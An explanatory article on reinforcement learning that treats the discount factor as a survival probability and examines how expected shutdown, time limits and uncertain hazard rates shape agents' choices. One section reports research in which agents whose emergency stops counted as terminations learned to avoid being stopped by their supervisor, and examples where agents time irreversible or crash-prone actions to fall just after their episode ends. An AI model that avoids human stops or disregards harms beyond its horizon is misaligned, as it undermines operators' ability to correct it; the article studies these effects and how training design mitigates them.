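# The discount factor as a survival probability, and how expected shutdown changes an agent's choices

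## What does a discount factor do, and why can it be read as a chance of survival?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The program must weigh rewards that come soon against rewards that come late, and it usually does this with a discount factor, written γ (gamma). This is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

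A risk of shutdown can also produce the figure of 8.1. Suppose the program values later rewards as much as immediate ones, but before each step there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody switches it off. It then has an 81 per cent chance of still running two steps from now, so the reward of 10 is again worth 8.1 on average. A program that accounts for possible shutdown can therefore make exactly the same choices as one that discounts later rewards by 10 per cent per step.

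This matters for AI safety because people do stop AI systems. They end sessions, retire old versions and shut systems down when something goes wrong. A system that expects this has less reason to look far ahead. That might make it harmless, since long schemes would no longer be worthwhile, or it might make it rash, since it would gain little by avoiding an irreversible step. Which is right depends on the details, starting with the arithmetic.

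### Agents, rewards and policies

The agent is the program that makes the choices, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent is in some state, which is a description of the situation (for a delivery robot, say, its position and battery charge). It picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, either an action or a probability for each available action. "Prefers" and "expects" are used here as shorthand for the results of a calculation and don't imply that the agent has an inner life.

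A Markov decision process is a model of this kind in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. If the robot is in the corridor with half a battery, how it got there makes no difference to what happens next.

To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. That number is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₖ is the reward k steps ahead. Since chance plays a part, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value function therefore gives the average return that a policy earns from each starting state, and the best policy is the one with the highest value.

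*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes two effects of the discount factor in this formula. First, it keeps the sum finite when the stream of rewards has no end, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards have an upper limit. Second, it makes the agent prefer to reach rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. This preference grows stronger as γ falls, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward affects the agent's choice.

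### The equivalence, step by step

Now suppose that rewards are not discounted, but the agent may be shut down, after which it takes no more actions and collects no more reward. Let the survival probability s be the chance that an agent running at one step is still running at the next. Assume that s is the same at every step and that the agent's actions don't affect it. For any fixed policy, let rₖ be the reward the agent would collect at step k if it were never shut down. The agent is certain to be running at step 0.

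1. To be running at step k, the agent must survive k times in a row. The chance of that is s × s × … × s, or sᵏ.
2. The agent's actual total is the plain sum of the rewards it lives to collect. Each rₖ enters this sum in full if the agent is still running at step k, and counts as zero otherwise.
3. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each step can have its own calculation.
4. Survival has nothing to do with what the agent does or where it is. The average contribution of step k is therefore the chance of being there, sᵏ, times the average of rₖ.
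5. Adding up the steps gives the average of r₀ + sr₁ + s²r₂ + s³r₃ + …

The last line is the policy's discounted value with γ = s. This argument holds for any policy, so policies rank in the same order in both problems, and the same policies are optimal in both.

Suppose the rewards are 5, 0 and 10, with nothing afterwards, and γ = 0.9. The discounted sum is 5 + 0 + 8.1 = 13.1. Now suppose the rewards are not discounted, but the agent has a 0.9 chance of surviving from each step to the next. With probability 0.1 it stops after step 0 with a total of 5, with probability 0.09 it stops after step 1, still with 5, and with probability 0.81 it reaches step 2 and has 15. The average total is 0.5 + 0.45 + 12.15 = 13.1, the same as the discounted sum.

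*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) proves the general result as this check does, by averaging over lifetimes. A run ends just after step m with probability sᵐ(1 − s), and by then the agent has collected r₀ through rₘ. A reward such as r₇ is collected in every run that lasts to step 7 or beyond, and the probabilities of those runs add up to s⁷. The paper concludes that a discounted problem with an infinite future is equivalent to one that ends with probability one, though there is no limit on how long a run can last.

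### Shutdown as a place the agent can go

The same result has another form that is often more convenient because it includes shutdown in the Markov decision process. We add an absorbing state, called the end, which always leads back to itself and gives zero reward. We then multiply the transition probabilities from every other state by γ and assign the remaining 1 − γ to the end. For example, if an action led to the corridor with probability 0.6 and to the lift with probability 0.4, those probabilities become 0.6γ and 0.4γ.

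What is a state worth in this altered model? It is worth the reward the agent gets now, plus γ times the average worth of the ordinary states that may come next, plus (1 − γ) times the worth of the end. The end is worth nothing, so the last term drops out. What remains is

value now = reward now + γ × average value next,

which is the equation that defines value in the discounted model. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe discounting in just this way, as a probability of 1 − γ, at every step and for every state and action, of entering a terminal state that pays nothing.

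The two models have the same equations, so an algorithm that solves one also solves the other, and its computation is the same in both cases.

### From Shapley to the textbooks

The link between discounting and stopping goes back to the early days of the subject. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced games in which two players move through a set of states and their joint choices determine the payoffs and where play goes next. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley required that play end with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* lifted that requirement and covered the special case in which one player is a dummy. With only one real player, the game is a Markov decision process.

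Shapley's stopping model differs slightly from the one above, at least as *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) presents it. Each time the game enters a state, it may stop at random, with a probability that can vary by state. Players receive a payoff only when the game stops. If the stopping probability is the same in every state, the expected payoff is (1 − γ) times the usual discounted sum. This constant factor doesn't change how strategies rank, so the players' best choices stay the same.

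For problems with a single agent, Ribera Borrell and colleagues trace the observation to Derman (1970) and to Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. Dewanto and Gallagher cite Proposition 5.3.1 in Puterman. The result is old and uncontroversial, but people have disagreed about how seriously to take it.

### How far ahead is far?

Take an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. Its discounted total is

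S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

In the series S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, so a discounted reward of 1 at every step forever is worth as much as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1.

If γ is read as the chance of surviving each step, 1/(1 − γ) is also the average number of steps the agent gets to act, counting the current one. The average stopping time is one lower in papers that count from 0, though the agent is the same. By Murphy's rule of thumb, an agent that expects to live for about T steps should use γ = 1 − 1/T. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to 20 steps, or two seconds.

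A discount factor, like a probability of shutdown, is defined per step, so its meaning depends on how long a step lasts. If the same robot acts twice as often and keeps γ = 0.95, its horizon shrinks to one second, although its prospects haven't changed.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a good summary of how quickly future rewards lose weight, but rewards beyond it still count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. Dewanto and Gallagher show that an agent loses at most γ^τ × r_max/(1 − γ) by ignoring everything from step τ onwards, where r_max is the largest possible reward. To bring that maximum loss down to 1 per cent of the largest possible total, an agent with γ = 0.99 has to look 459 steps ahead, more than four and a half times its effective horizon.

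Realistic lifetimes require discount factors very close to 1. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, consider an industrial process whose controller acts once an hour and which has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hours, so γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7, which gives γ ≈ 0.999998. The effective horizon, or average lifetime, is then about 56 years. It is much longer than 20 years because 70 per cent of machines are still running at that point and, under a constant risk of failure, some of them will last far longer.

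### Impatience and risk together

An agent can be impatient and at risk at once. Write β for its pure time preference, the weight it gives to a reward one step later when survival is certain. Write h for the hazard rate, the probability of shutdown at the next step for an agent that is still running, so that h = 1 − s. A reward k steps ahead then loses weight twice, by βᵏ for the delay and by (1 − h)ᵏ for the chance that the agent is no longer there. The two combine into

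γ = β(1 − h)

and the effective horizon becomes 1/(1 − β(1 − h)).

The following table shows the effect of a rising hazard on a fairly patient agent, with β = 0.99. The last column gives the largest number of steps the agent would wait for a reward of 2 rather than take a reward of 1 now.

| Hazard rate h | Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps ahead | Longest wait for a doubled reward |
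|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 68 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | about 50 steps | 0.82 | 34 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.891 | about 9 steps | 0.32 | 6 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | about 2 steps | 0.0009 | none |

For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step roughly halves the horizon, from 100 steps to about 50. At a 50 per cent risk, the agent will not wait even one step to double its reward, because a reward of 2 one step later is worth 2 × 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.99, slightly less than a reward of 1 now.

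When impatience, 1 − β, and hazard, h, are both small, 1 − γ is very nearly their sum, so the larger of the two has the most effect. At h = 0.1, the agent's impatience hardly matters, since making it perfectly patient (β = 1) would only lengthen its horizon from 9 steps to 10. Similarly, adding a small risk of shutdown barely changes the behaviour of a very impatient agent.

Only the product of β and the survival probability appears in the formula, so an observer cannot tell from an agent's choices how much of its discounting comes from each. An agent with γ = 0.891 might have β = 0.99 and face a hazard of 0.1, or it might have β = 0.891 and face no hazard. Dewanto and Gallagher's classification also blurs the two causes. They distinguish the time value of rewards (a dislike of waiting, inflation, interest) from random termination (such as engine failure, death, or somebody shutting down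 a robot). Yet they put the risk that a business has to be abandoned under the time value of rewards, although by their own account of termination it does not obviously belong there.

### When the equivalence holds

The proof made assumptions, and it is worth seeing what each of them does.

Start with the constant hazard. If the risk changes from step to step, the weight on a distant reward is the product of all the different survival probabilities on the way there, and in general no single γ reproduces it. A known end date is the extreme case. An agent with exactly ten steps left should give full weight to all ten and none to the eleventh, and its best action will depend on the clock. Dewanto and Gallagher have a nice example from basketball, where a shot from beyond the half-court line is the right choice only in the last seconds of the game. Under a constant hazard there are no last seconds.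 An agent that has survived a thousand steps has the same expected future as it had at the start, which is why a fixed policy that ignores the clock can be optimal. (An agent that does not know its hazard is in a different position again, since survival is then evidence about the risk.)

Next, the agent must have no influence over its own survival. Step 4 of the proof relied on this, as does the proof by Ribera Borrell and colleagues, who stress that the assumption often fails in practice. For example, a robot's run may end when it reaches its target, and how soon that happens depends on the policy. Once actions affect the hazard, the agent has reason to avoid or seek shutdown, depending among other things on whether the rewards ahead are positive or negative, and a constant discount factor does not capture this.

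The formula assumes that the value after shutdown is zero, but a fixed payment at shutdown, the same for every policy, would not change the agent's choices. The agent cannot affect when shutdown comes, so the payment would add the same amount to every policy's value. The assumption matters when the value at shutdown depends on the state of the world the agent leaves behind. For example, an agent whose goal is that a bridge should stand has reason to care about the bridge after its own last step, but the discounted sum counts only the rewards it collects before shutdown.

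Finally, the agent must maximise expected reward, because the two problems agree only on average. With a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.9 and no shutdown, the discounted total is always 10. With a 10 per cent chance of shutdown at each step and no discounting, the total is still 10 on average, but one run in ten stops after a single reward, more than half end within seven steps, and the standard deviation is about 9.5. An agent that dislikes risk would strongly prefer the guaranteed total. An agent that maximises the expected sum is indifferent between the two, and the equivalence is proved for that kind of agent. Ribera Borrell and colleagues also caution that learning algorithms may behave differently on the two versions even though the averages are equal.

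### A discount factor that nobody believes

Murphy writes that, in general, the discount factor reflects an assumption about the chance that the interaction will end. This suggests that when an engineer trains an agent with γ = 0.99, the agent or the engineer expects a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at every step. Dewanto and Gallagher more carefully distinguish two cases. In some problems, the discount factor is part of the environment, because rewards really do lose value with time or the process really may stop. In others, the engineer introduces it as part of the solution method. They call this kind of discount factor artificial, and they regard any interpretation of it as a chance of survival as artificial too.

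When nothing in the problem itself calls for discounting, people use it mostly for mathematical convenience. Many algorithms start with a guess at the value function and repeatedly improve it. With γ below 1, each round shrinks the gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, so the process converges to the same answer from any starting guess. Without discounting, that guarantee is lost. A lower γ also makes some estimates less noisy, because distant and uncertain rewards count for less, but it biases them towards the short term.

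Dewanto and Gallagher showed the trade-off in an experiment that trained agents with different values of γ on a small grid navigation task. The agents used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much each action is worth in each state. High values of γ slowed learning, while low values led to policies that fell short of the best long-run average reward. The lowest γ that still produced the best policy was about 0.83. Read as a survival probability, this means a 17 per cent risk of shutdown per step and a horizon of about six steps, but the value did not come from any such risk. This critical value differs between tasks and is hard to calculate even with complete knowledge of the task.

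Common practice is also good evidence that a typical γ expresses no belief about shutdown. Researchers who train with a discount factor usually stop every run after the same fixed number of steps, then score the agent by its undiscounted total reward. If they meant γ as a chance of survival, they would draw the length of each run at random. Dewanto and Gallagher count this mismatch as an argument for dropping artificial discounting altogether and maximising average reward. Whether or not one accepts that proposal, their view of what γ means seems more accurate than Murphy's.

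The theorem holds wherever γ came from, so an agent with an artificial discount factor of 0.891 acts exactly like a perfectly patient agent that faces a hazard of 0.109. The source of γ matters when the hazard changes. Suppose two agents both start with γ = 0.891, and their operators cut the real hazard from 0.1 to 0.01. If one agent has β = 0.99 and takes the hazard into account, it should extend its horizon from about 9 steps to about 50. If the other has 0.891 written into its code, and no other representation of shutdown, it will go on planning about 9 steps ahead.

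Both kinds of discounting can operate at once in training. The discount factor the engineer sets is then β, and real shutdowns enter through the transitions to the end state. If β is 0.99 and each run has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, the combined γ is about 0.98. If the learning algorithm assigns zero value to the future after a stop, the best policy for it to learn has a horizon of about 50 steps, half the 100 steps that β alone would give.

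## What does a trained agent do when it learns that its episode will end?

Researchers usually train an agent in episodes, which are separate runs that each start afresh. An episode may end because of an event in the task, such as a walking robot falling over, or because it reaches a limit the researcher has set, such as 1,000 steps. After thousands of episodes, an agent may still act as if it had unlimited time, or it may have learned to behave differently in the last few steps. Which of these happens depends on how the learning algorithm records an ending and on whether the agent can tell that one is near.

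### How an ending enters the value function

Most of the algorithms discussed here learn by bootstrapping, which means that they use one estimate to correct another. After each step, the algorithm takes its estimate of the value of the state the agent has just left and moves it towards a target. While the episode continues, the target is

reward + γ × estimated value of the next state.

When the episode terminates, the agent can collect no more reward, so the learning target is the final reward alone. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 and the algorithm estimates the next state's value at 50. With γ = 0.99, the target is 50.5 if the episode continues and 1 if it terminates. States that often come just before termination therefore get low values, and the agent learns to avoid them if it can, without needing any other representation of shutdown.

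This works for falls because the robot's posture gives some warning of them, but it gives no warning of a time limit. The robot may stand in the same posture on its 500th step and on its last, yet the targets will be 50.5 and 1. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) explains that an agent without a clock averages these conflicting targets. In effect, it learns that every state carries some chance of termination.

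Take a robot that stands still, earns 1 per step and stops after 1,000 steps. Every step looks the same to the agent, and one step in 1,000 leads to a termination. With γ = 0.99, its estimate v settles where

v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.999 × v,

which gives v ≈ 91. An agent with a pure time preference of 0.99 and a hazard rate of 0.001 would have the same value. The rewards that actually remain are worth about 100 at the start of the episode and 1 on the last step, but the estimate is 91 throughout. The algorithm has turned a fixed deadline into a constant hazard.

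This hazard depends on the agent's own behaviour, unlike the one in the basic model. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps learns a 1/T chance of termination there. If it always left that state at once, it would learn that the chance was zero. The apparent risk therefore shifts as the policy changes during training, although the time limit stays the same.

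The same paper shows the problem on a small grid whose two goals give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying put gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps if the agent has not reached a goal. The agent starts in a random cell and learns by Q-learning. If it cannot observe the time, it learns that one step in three ends the episode in any cell not next to a goal, so it multiplies the value of the next cell by 0.99 × 2/3 = 0.66.

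That is a steep discount, but it still gives value to cells from which the agent can't reach any goal in time. By this formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal would be worth about 12, although no episode lasts four steps. The agent heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time, and it loses reward with every move. An agent that knows how much time is left goes to the nearest goal if it can reach it and otherwise stays where it is.

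### Waiting for the last moment

If the deadline is a real part of the task, the remedy is to include the remaining time in the agent's observations. Pardo and colleagues call an agent with this information "time-aware".

Their simplest example is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where staying put earns nothing. It can jump to state B for a reward of 1, but B is a trap with no exit and costs 1 on every later step. In an episode of ten steps, jumping at once brings 1 − 9 = −8, while jumping on the tenth step brings 1, because the episode ends before the trap has cost anything. The time-aware agent can learn to wait for nine steps and then jump. Without a clock, the agent has to treat all ten steps alike, and its best policy is never to jump. (A constant hazard offers no last step to wait for either, so the choice there depends on how large the hazard is.)

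The jump is irreversible. Because the agent can see the deadline, it delays the jump at first, then jumps when the bad consequences would come after its rewards stop, which makes the jump worthwhile. This can happen even if the agent isn't impatient.

In the Queue of Cars problem, a deadline affects how much risk is worth taking. The agent drives a car in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit, and receives a reward of 1 only if it reaches the exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50 per cent chance of moving forward one slot, or overtake, with an 80 per cent chance of moving forward and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which ends the episode.

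With unlimited time, the agent is certain to arrive if it stays in the queue, but arrives only about 35 per cent of the time if it overtakes at every step. With a deadline, the better choice depends on how many steps are left and how far the agent is from the exit. One slot away with two steps left, it should stay in the queue, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of arriving, against 88 per cent if it overtakes. With one step left, it should overtake, which gives it an 80 per cent chance, against 50 per cent if it stays. Two slots away, overtaking is already the better choice with three steps left, but not with four.

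Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The time-aware agent learned to adapt its overtaking to the time left and the distance to the exit. The agent that wasn't given the time left could only learn a fixed mixture of the two actions for each position. It learned different mixtures when trained with different random seeds, and none of them was optimal.

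### Nineteen control tasks and a dive

The larger experiment used 19 standard control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, including balancing a pole and making simulated bodies walk. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps in every task but one, where they lasted 50. The researchers ran PPO with ten random seeds per task, with and without a clock, at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 1. The clock was one extra number between −1 and 1 in the agent's observations.

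The agent's expectation of an ending was partly stated and partly learned, because the observation included how much time was left, but the agent had to learn from experience that rewards stopped when the time ran out.

With γ = 0.99, the two versions often did equally well at first, but then the agent without a clock stopped improving, as happened on the walking tasks Walker2d and Humanoid. A beginner falls long before the time limit, so it rarely meets the conflicting targets, whereas a skilled walker reaches the limit repeatedly. With γ = 1, the conflict is much larger because all the remaining rewards count in full, and the agent without a clock often got drastically worse during training. On the pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent learned that the value of its position fell as time ran out, while the other agent learned a constant value, much as in the example of the robot that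 stands still.

The clock helped on several tasks but was not always essential. Pardo and colleagues list reasons why agents without one often do reasonably well. The time limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, another observation, such as the distance covered, may reveal the time, or γ may be low enough to make the conflict small.

The best-known result comes from Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward and for staying upright. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent hopped normally until just before the end, then threw itself forward in what the researchers call a "photo finish". The dive gained it some distance, but it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The agent without a clock didn't learn to dive. With γ = 1, its training was unstable, and it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

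Diving is the correct solution to the problem the agent faced. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) makes the same point with a racing car that must complete a fixed number of laps. If the episode terminates at the finish line, the car loses no reward for being about to crash just beyond it. This is harmless in a simulator, because the next episode begins with an undamaged car. On a real track, the car would still crash, and the agent's objective would not penalize the crash.

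### Treating the time limit as an interruption

Often, though, the time limit isn't part of the task. A researcher who wants a robot to walk indefinitely may still stop it every few hundred steps so that it practices from many different starting positions. For this case, Pardo and colleagues propose partial-episode bootstrapping. When the time limit stops an episode, the algorithm keeps the value of the next state in the target, as if the episode had continued. Only an ending that belongs to the task, such as a fall, reduces the target to the reward alone.

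On the grid with two goals, this changes which goal the agent chooses. The agent still trains on three-step episodes, but it learns to head for the goal worth 50 from every cell, which is the best policy when time is unlimited.

The researchers then trained Hopper and Walker2d in this way with γ = 0.99. Both did much better than agents trained with ordinary PPO when test episodes could last up to a million steps. Hopper learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. (The paper gives the length of the training episodes as 200 steps in its introduction and 300 in its description of the experiment.) The agent's effective horizon was only 100 steps, but that is enough for hopping, because the agent can prevent a fall by looking a little way ahead at each step.

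"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" also describes a task with no natural end, in which a ball pushes a cube to a target and the target then moves somewhere else. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the one trained without it.

Partial-episode bootstrapping also helps algorithms that store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. A stored timeout reflects where an earlier version of the agent was when time ran out, so it becomes misleading as the policy changes. On a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, Q-learning got rapidly worse as the buffer grew. With partial-episode bootstrapping, it learned much faster, and buffer size made almost no difference.

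These experiments separate the effect of being stopped from the effect of expecting to be stopped. Both Hopper agents trained on short episodes. The one that dives could see the deadline and got no credit for anything after it. The one that goes on for a million steps got credit for estimated rewards after the cutoff, though it never reached those steps in training.

### "Terminated" and "truncated"

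The results date from 2018, but standard software took some years to reflect them. Gym, OpenAI's library of training environments, used to return the same signal, "done", whether an episode ended in a fall or a timeout. A separate field gave the reason, but many programs ignored it. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, handled the difference correctly.

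Gym 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals, which its successor Gymnasium has kept. "Terminated" means that the task itself ended the episode, so the learning target is the reward alone. "Truncated" means that something outside the task cut the episode short, so the target should include the value of the next state. A time limit can be either. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* classes it as a termination if it is inherent in the task, in which case the agent's observations must include the remaining time.

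SB3-Contrib's *Gym Wrappers* supplies a ready-made clock for this purpose. It has a test mode that holds the clock at zero, so a researcher can check whether the agent relies on it too much. This can easily happen if a task always starts the same way and involves no chance, because the agent can then learn what to do at each tick and ignore everything else it observes.

Gym's developers also considered returning a discount factor at every step, as Google's TensorFlow Agents library does. This design directly applies the link between discounting and survival, since a termination is a step with a discount factor of zero. The developers rejected it partly because it would have been hard to tell which tutorials had adopted the change, and partly because Gym supplies environments and leaves the learning method to the user.

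Some agents learn to estimate, from their current state, the probability that their episode will end. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes an agent that trains on the predictions of its own model of the environment. Part of that model learns to predict the discount factor, which is 0.999 during an episode and 0 at a termination, so the prediction contains an estimate of the probability of termination. A later version of the system, summarised in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), instead predicts a flag for whether the episode continues, which separates the survival estimate from γ.

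By 2026, the distinction was routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard practice for algorithms that reuse old experience, and *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast GPU training code, has it built in. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the most consequential implementation detail in reinforcement learning.

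### What happens when the label changes

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) extended the 2018 results to a harder setting by training simulated legged robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that uses a replay buffer. SAC had lagged behind PPO when thousands of simulations ran in parallel, and they traced part of the problem to SAC treating timeouts as failures.

After a timeout, the simulator resets the robot and returns its new starting position, so a program that computes the value of "the next state" uses that position instead of the one the robot had reached. Sabatini and colleagues corrected this by storing the position just before the reset and recalculating its value each time the algorithm used it. With this and three other changes, SAC matched or beat PPO on seven robots. The result fits the earlier findings, but it doesn't show how much of the gain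 came from the treatment of timeouts.

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, tried the opposite change and removed terminations even for falls. When their Hopper fell, the simulator stood it up again, and the algorithm treated this as one more step in an endless run. The robot learned to dive forward, fall, get reset and dive again. Diving was faster than hopping, and a fall now lost it only one step's reward of 1 for staying upright. It earned a higher average reward in most runs, but less than 1,000 between resets, which is about what it would have got by standing still.

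Hopper dived once in the photo finish, when it had almost no future reward left to lose, but here it dived all the time because a fall no longer took away its later rewards. In ordinary training, losing those rewards acts as a large penalty for falling that nobody wrote into the reward function. Without it, Farrahi and Mahmood had to add a penalty of 500 for each fall. They also removed the constant reward for staying upright, and the agent then did as well as one trained with terminations.

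A human operator's stop button can carry the same hidden penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents whose supervisor could trigger an emergency stop. In one experiment on Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent has to land a small spacecraft, they continued training an existing policy with no added reward or penalty for being stopped. The policy should have changed little. But when they recorded each emergency stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings fell sharply.

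This happens because the update target excludes the value of everything that would have followed a stop that counts as a termination. In this experiment, that loss outweighed the influence of the original policy. An agent that avoids being stopped may still fail at its task. In other runs, agents trained only to avoid interventions did so by staying away from the ground, where the supervisor might have stopped them but where they also had to land.

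Pronovost and colleagues therefore record an emergency stop as a truncation and give it an explicit penalty of 1. The agent still has a reason to avoid the behaviour that led to the stop, but the designer now chooses how strong that reason is.

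## How does uncertainty about the shutdown rate change the horizon?

The agent in the basic model knows its chance of shutdown, and the time-aware Hopper knows how much time it has left, but an agent in use may have only a rough idea of the risk. Suppose a robot starts work in an unfamiliar factory. In half of all factories, the staff switch such robots off with probability 0.2 at every step, and in the other half they never do. The robot's expected hazard rate is 0.1, but it should not plan as if it knew the rate was 0.1, because its chance of still running after ten steps is about 55 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for a robot whose rate is known to be 0.1.

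If it is still running after those ten steps, it is probably in a safe factory. The chance that it is in a dangerous one has fallen from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent, and its expected hazard has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.02. This lower expected hazard lengthens its horizon, even though nothing in the factory has changed.

### From a belief about the hazard to a discount curve

In experiments on time preference, subjects chose as if the hazard fell with increasing delay. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that uncertainty about a constant hazard could produce this pattern.

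The mathematics is simplest in continuous time, with the hazard rate written λ (lambda). A rate of 0.1 gives a 9.5 per cent chance of shutdown within one unit of time. The agent's belief about λ is a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers and can take many shapes. It has parameters α and β₀, an average of α/β₀, and a probability density at λ proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−β₀λ). (β₀ is unrelated to the pure time preference β.) The survival curve follows in four steps.

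1. If the agent knew λ, its chance of surviving to time t would be e^(−λt).
2. Since it doesn't know λ, it averages e^(−λt) over its belief.
3. Multiplying the density by e^(−λt) gives λ^(α−1) × e^(−(β₀+t)λ), up to a constant. This is the same curve with β₀ + t in place of β₀.
4. The area under such a curve is proportional to 1/β₀^α before the multiplication and to 1/(β₀ + t)^α after it. The average is the second area divided by the first.

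The chance of surviving to time t is therefore

S(t) = (1 + t/β₀)^(−α).

This curve is hyperbolic. It loses a smaller fraction of its height in each successive unit of time, whereas an exponential curve always loses the same fraction.

The third step also shows how the agent should learn from its own survival. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of each λ by the chance of surviving to time t at that rate, which is again e^(−λt). Its new belief is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β₀ + t, so its expected hazard is α/(β₀ + t).

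With α = 1 and β₀ = 10, the numbers are as follows.

| Time survived | Expected hazard | Chance of surviving 10 more units | Further time it has an even chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 40 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 100 |

The last column serves as the horizon because the average remaining lifetime is infinite when α = 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) proves that an endless stream of rewards has finite value if α is above 1 and the rewards have an upper limit. For α of 1 or less, a steady positive reward has infinite value. When α is above 1, the average remaining lifetime is (β₀ + t)/(α − 1), which also grows as the agent survives.

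The more unsure the agent is about the shutdown rate at the start, the faster its patience grows as it survives. Suppose it had also seen 20 similar agents shut down over a combined 200 units of running time. Its belief would then have α = 21 and β₀ = 210. The expected hazard would still start at 0.1, but after 90 units of survival it would fall only to 0.07, rather than to 0.01. With overwhelming evidence that the rate is 0.1, the agent would learn almost nothing from its own survival, and the basic model would apply.

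The agent's growing patience can also be a mistake. If the true shutdown rate is 0.1, about one agent in 8,000 survives 90 units of time, and that agent will estimate the rate at a tenth of its true value. The derivation also assumes a constant rate. If operators retire old versions on a schedule, an agent that has run for a long time may be close to shutdown.

### Does the agent change its mind?

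Hyperbolic discounting is often considered inconsistent. Suppose the agent in the table can choose between a reward of 6 now and a reward of 10 after ten units of time. Its chance of surviving that long is 0.5, so the larger reward is worth 5 and the agent takes the 6.

If both rewards come 30 units later, the smaller reward of 6 arrives at time 30 and the larger reward of 10 at time 40. The agent has a 0.25 chance of surviving to time 30 and a 0.2 chance of surviving to time 40. The smaller reward is therefore worth 1.5 and the larger one 2, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one.

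When time 30 arrives and the agent can choose again, the two rewards are exactly as far away as they were in the first offer, when it took the 6. But the agent has now survived 30 units, so its chance of surviving ten more is 0.8. That makes the 10 worth 8, and the agent keeps to its plan. It would change its mind only if it ignored its survival and restarted the original curve, which would make the 10 worth 5 again. An agent might do this if it kept no record of how long it had been running.

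For any survival curve S(t), surviving to time 30 doesn't change how the agent ranks a reward at time 30 against one at time 40. The chance of surviving from time 30 to time 40 is S(40)/S(30), and the agent already used that ratio when it made its plan. Surviving to time 30 only divides the value of both rewards by S(30).

Ko and Huh (2026) show in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* that, under mild conditions, only exponential discounting is both multiplicative and time-homogeneous. A discount curve is multiplicative if the weight from now to a later date equals the weight from now to any date in between times the weight from that date to the later one. It is time-homogeneous if the weight depends only on the length of the delay. Updating on survival gives multiplicative weights, and restarting the curve gives time-homogeneous ones. A known constant hazard gives exponential discounting, so an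 agent facing one doesn't have to choose between updating and restarting.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that the term "hyperbolic discounting" covers two different things. A person may choose differently today depending on whether the choice concerns the near or the far future, or may change an earlier decision as its date approaches. Sozou's model explains the first and predicts the opposite of the second. For example, someone might decide in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April rather than eight hours on 15 April. Most people would be tempted to postpone the job as 1 April came near. In Sozou's model, the longer the task has remained, the less likely it is to go away by 15 April, so the person should be more determined than before to do it early.

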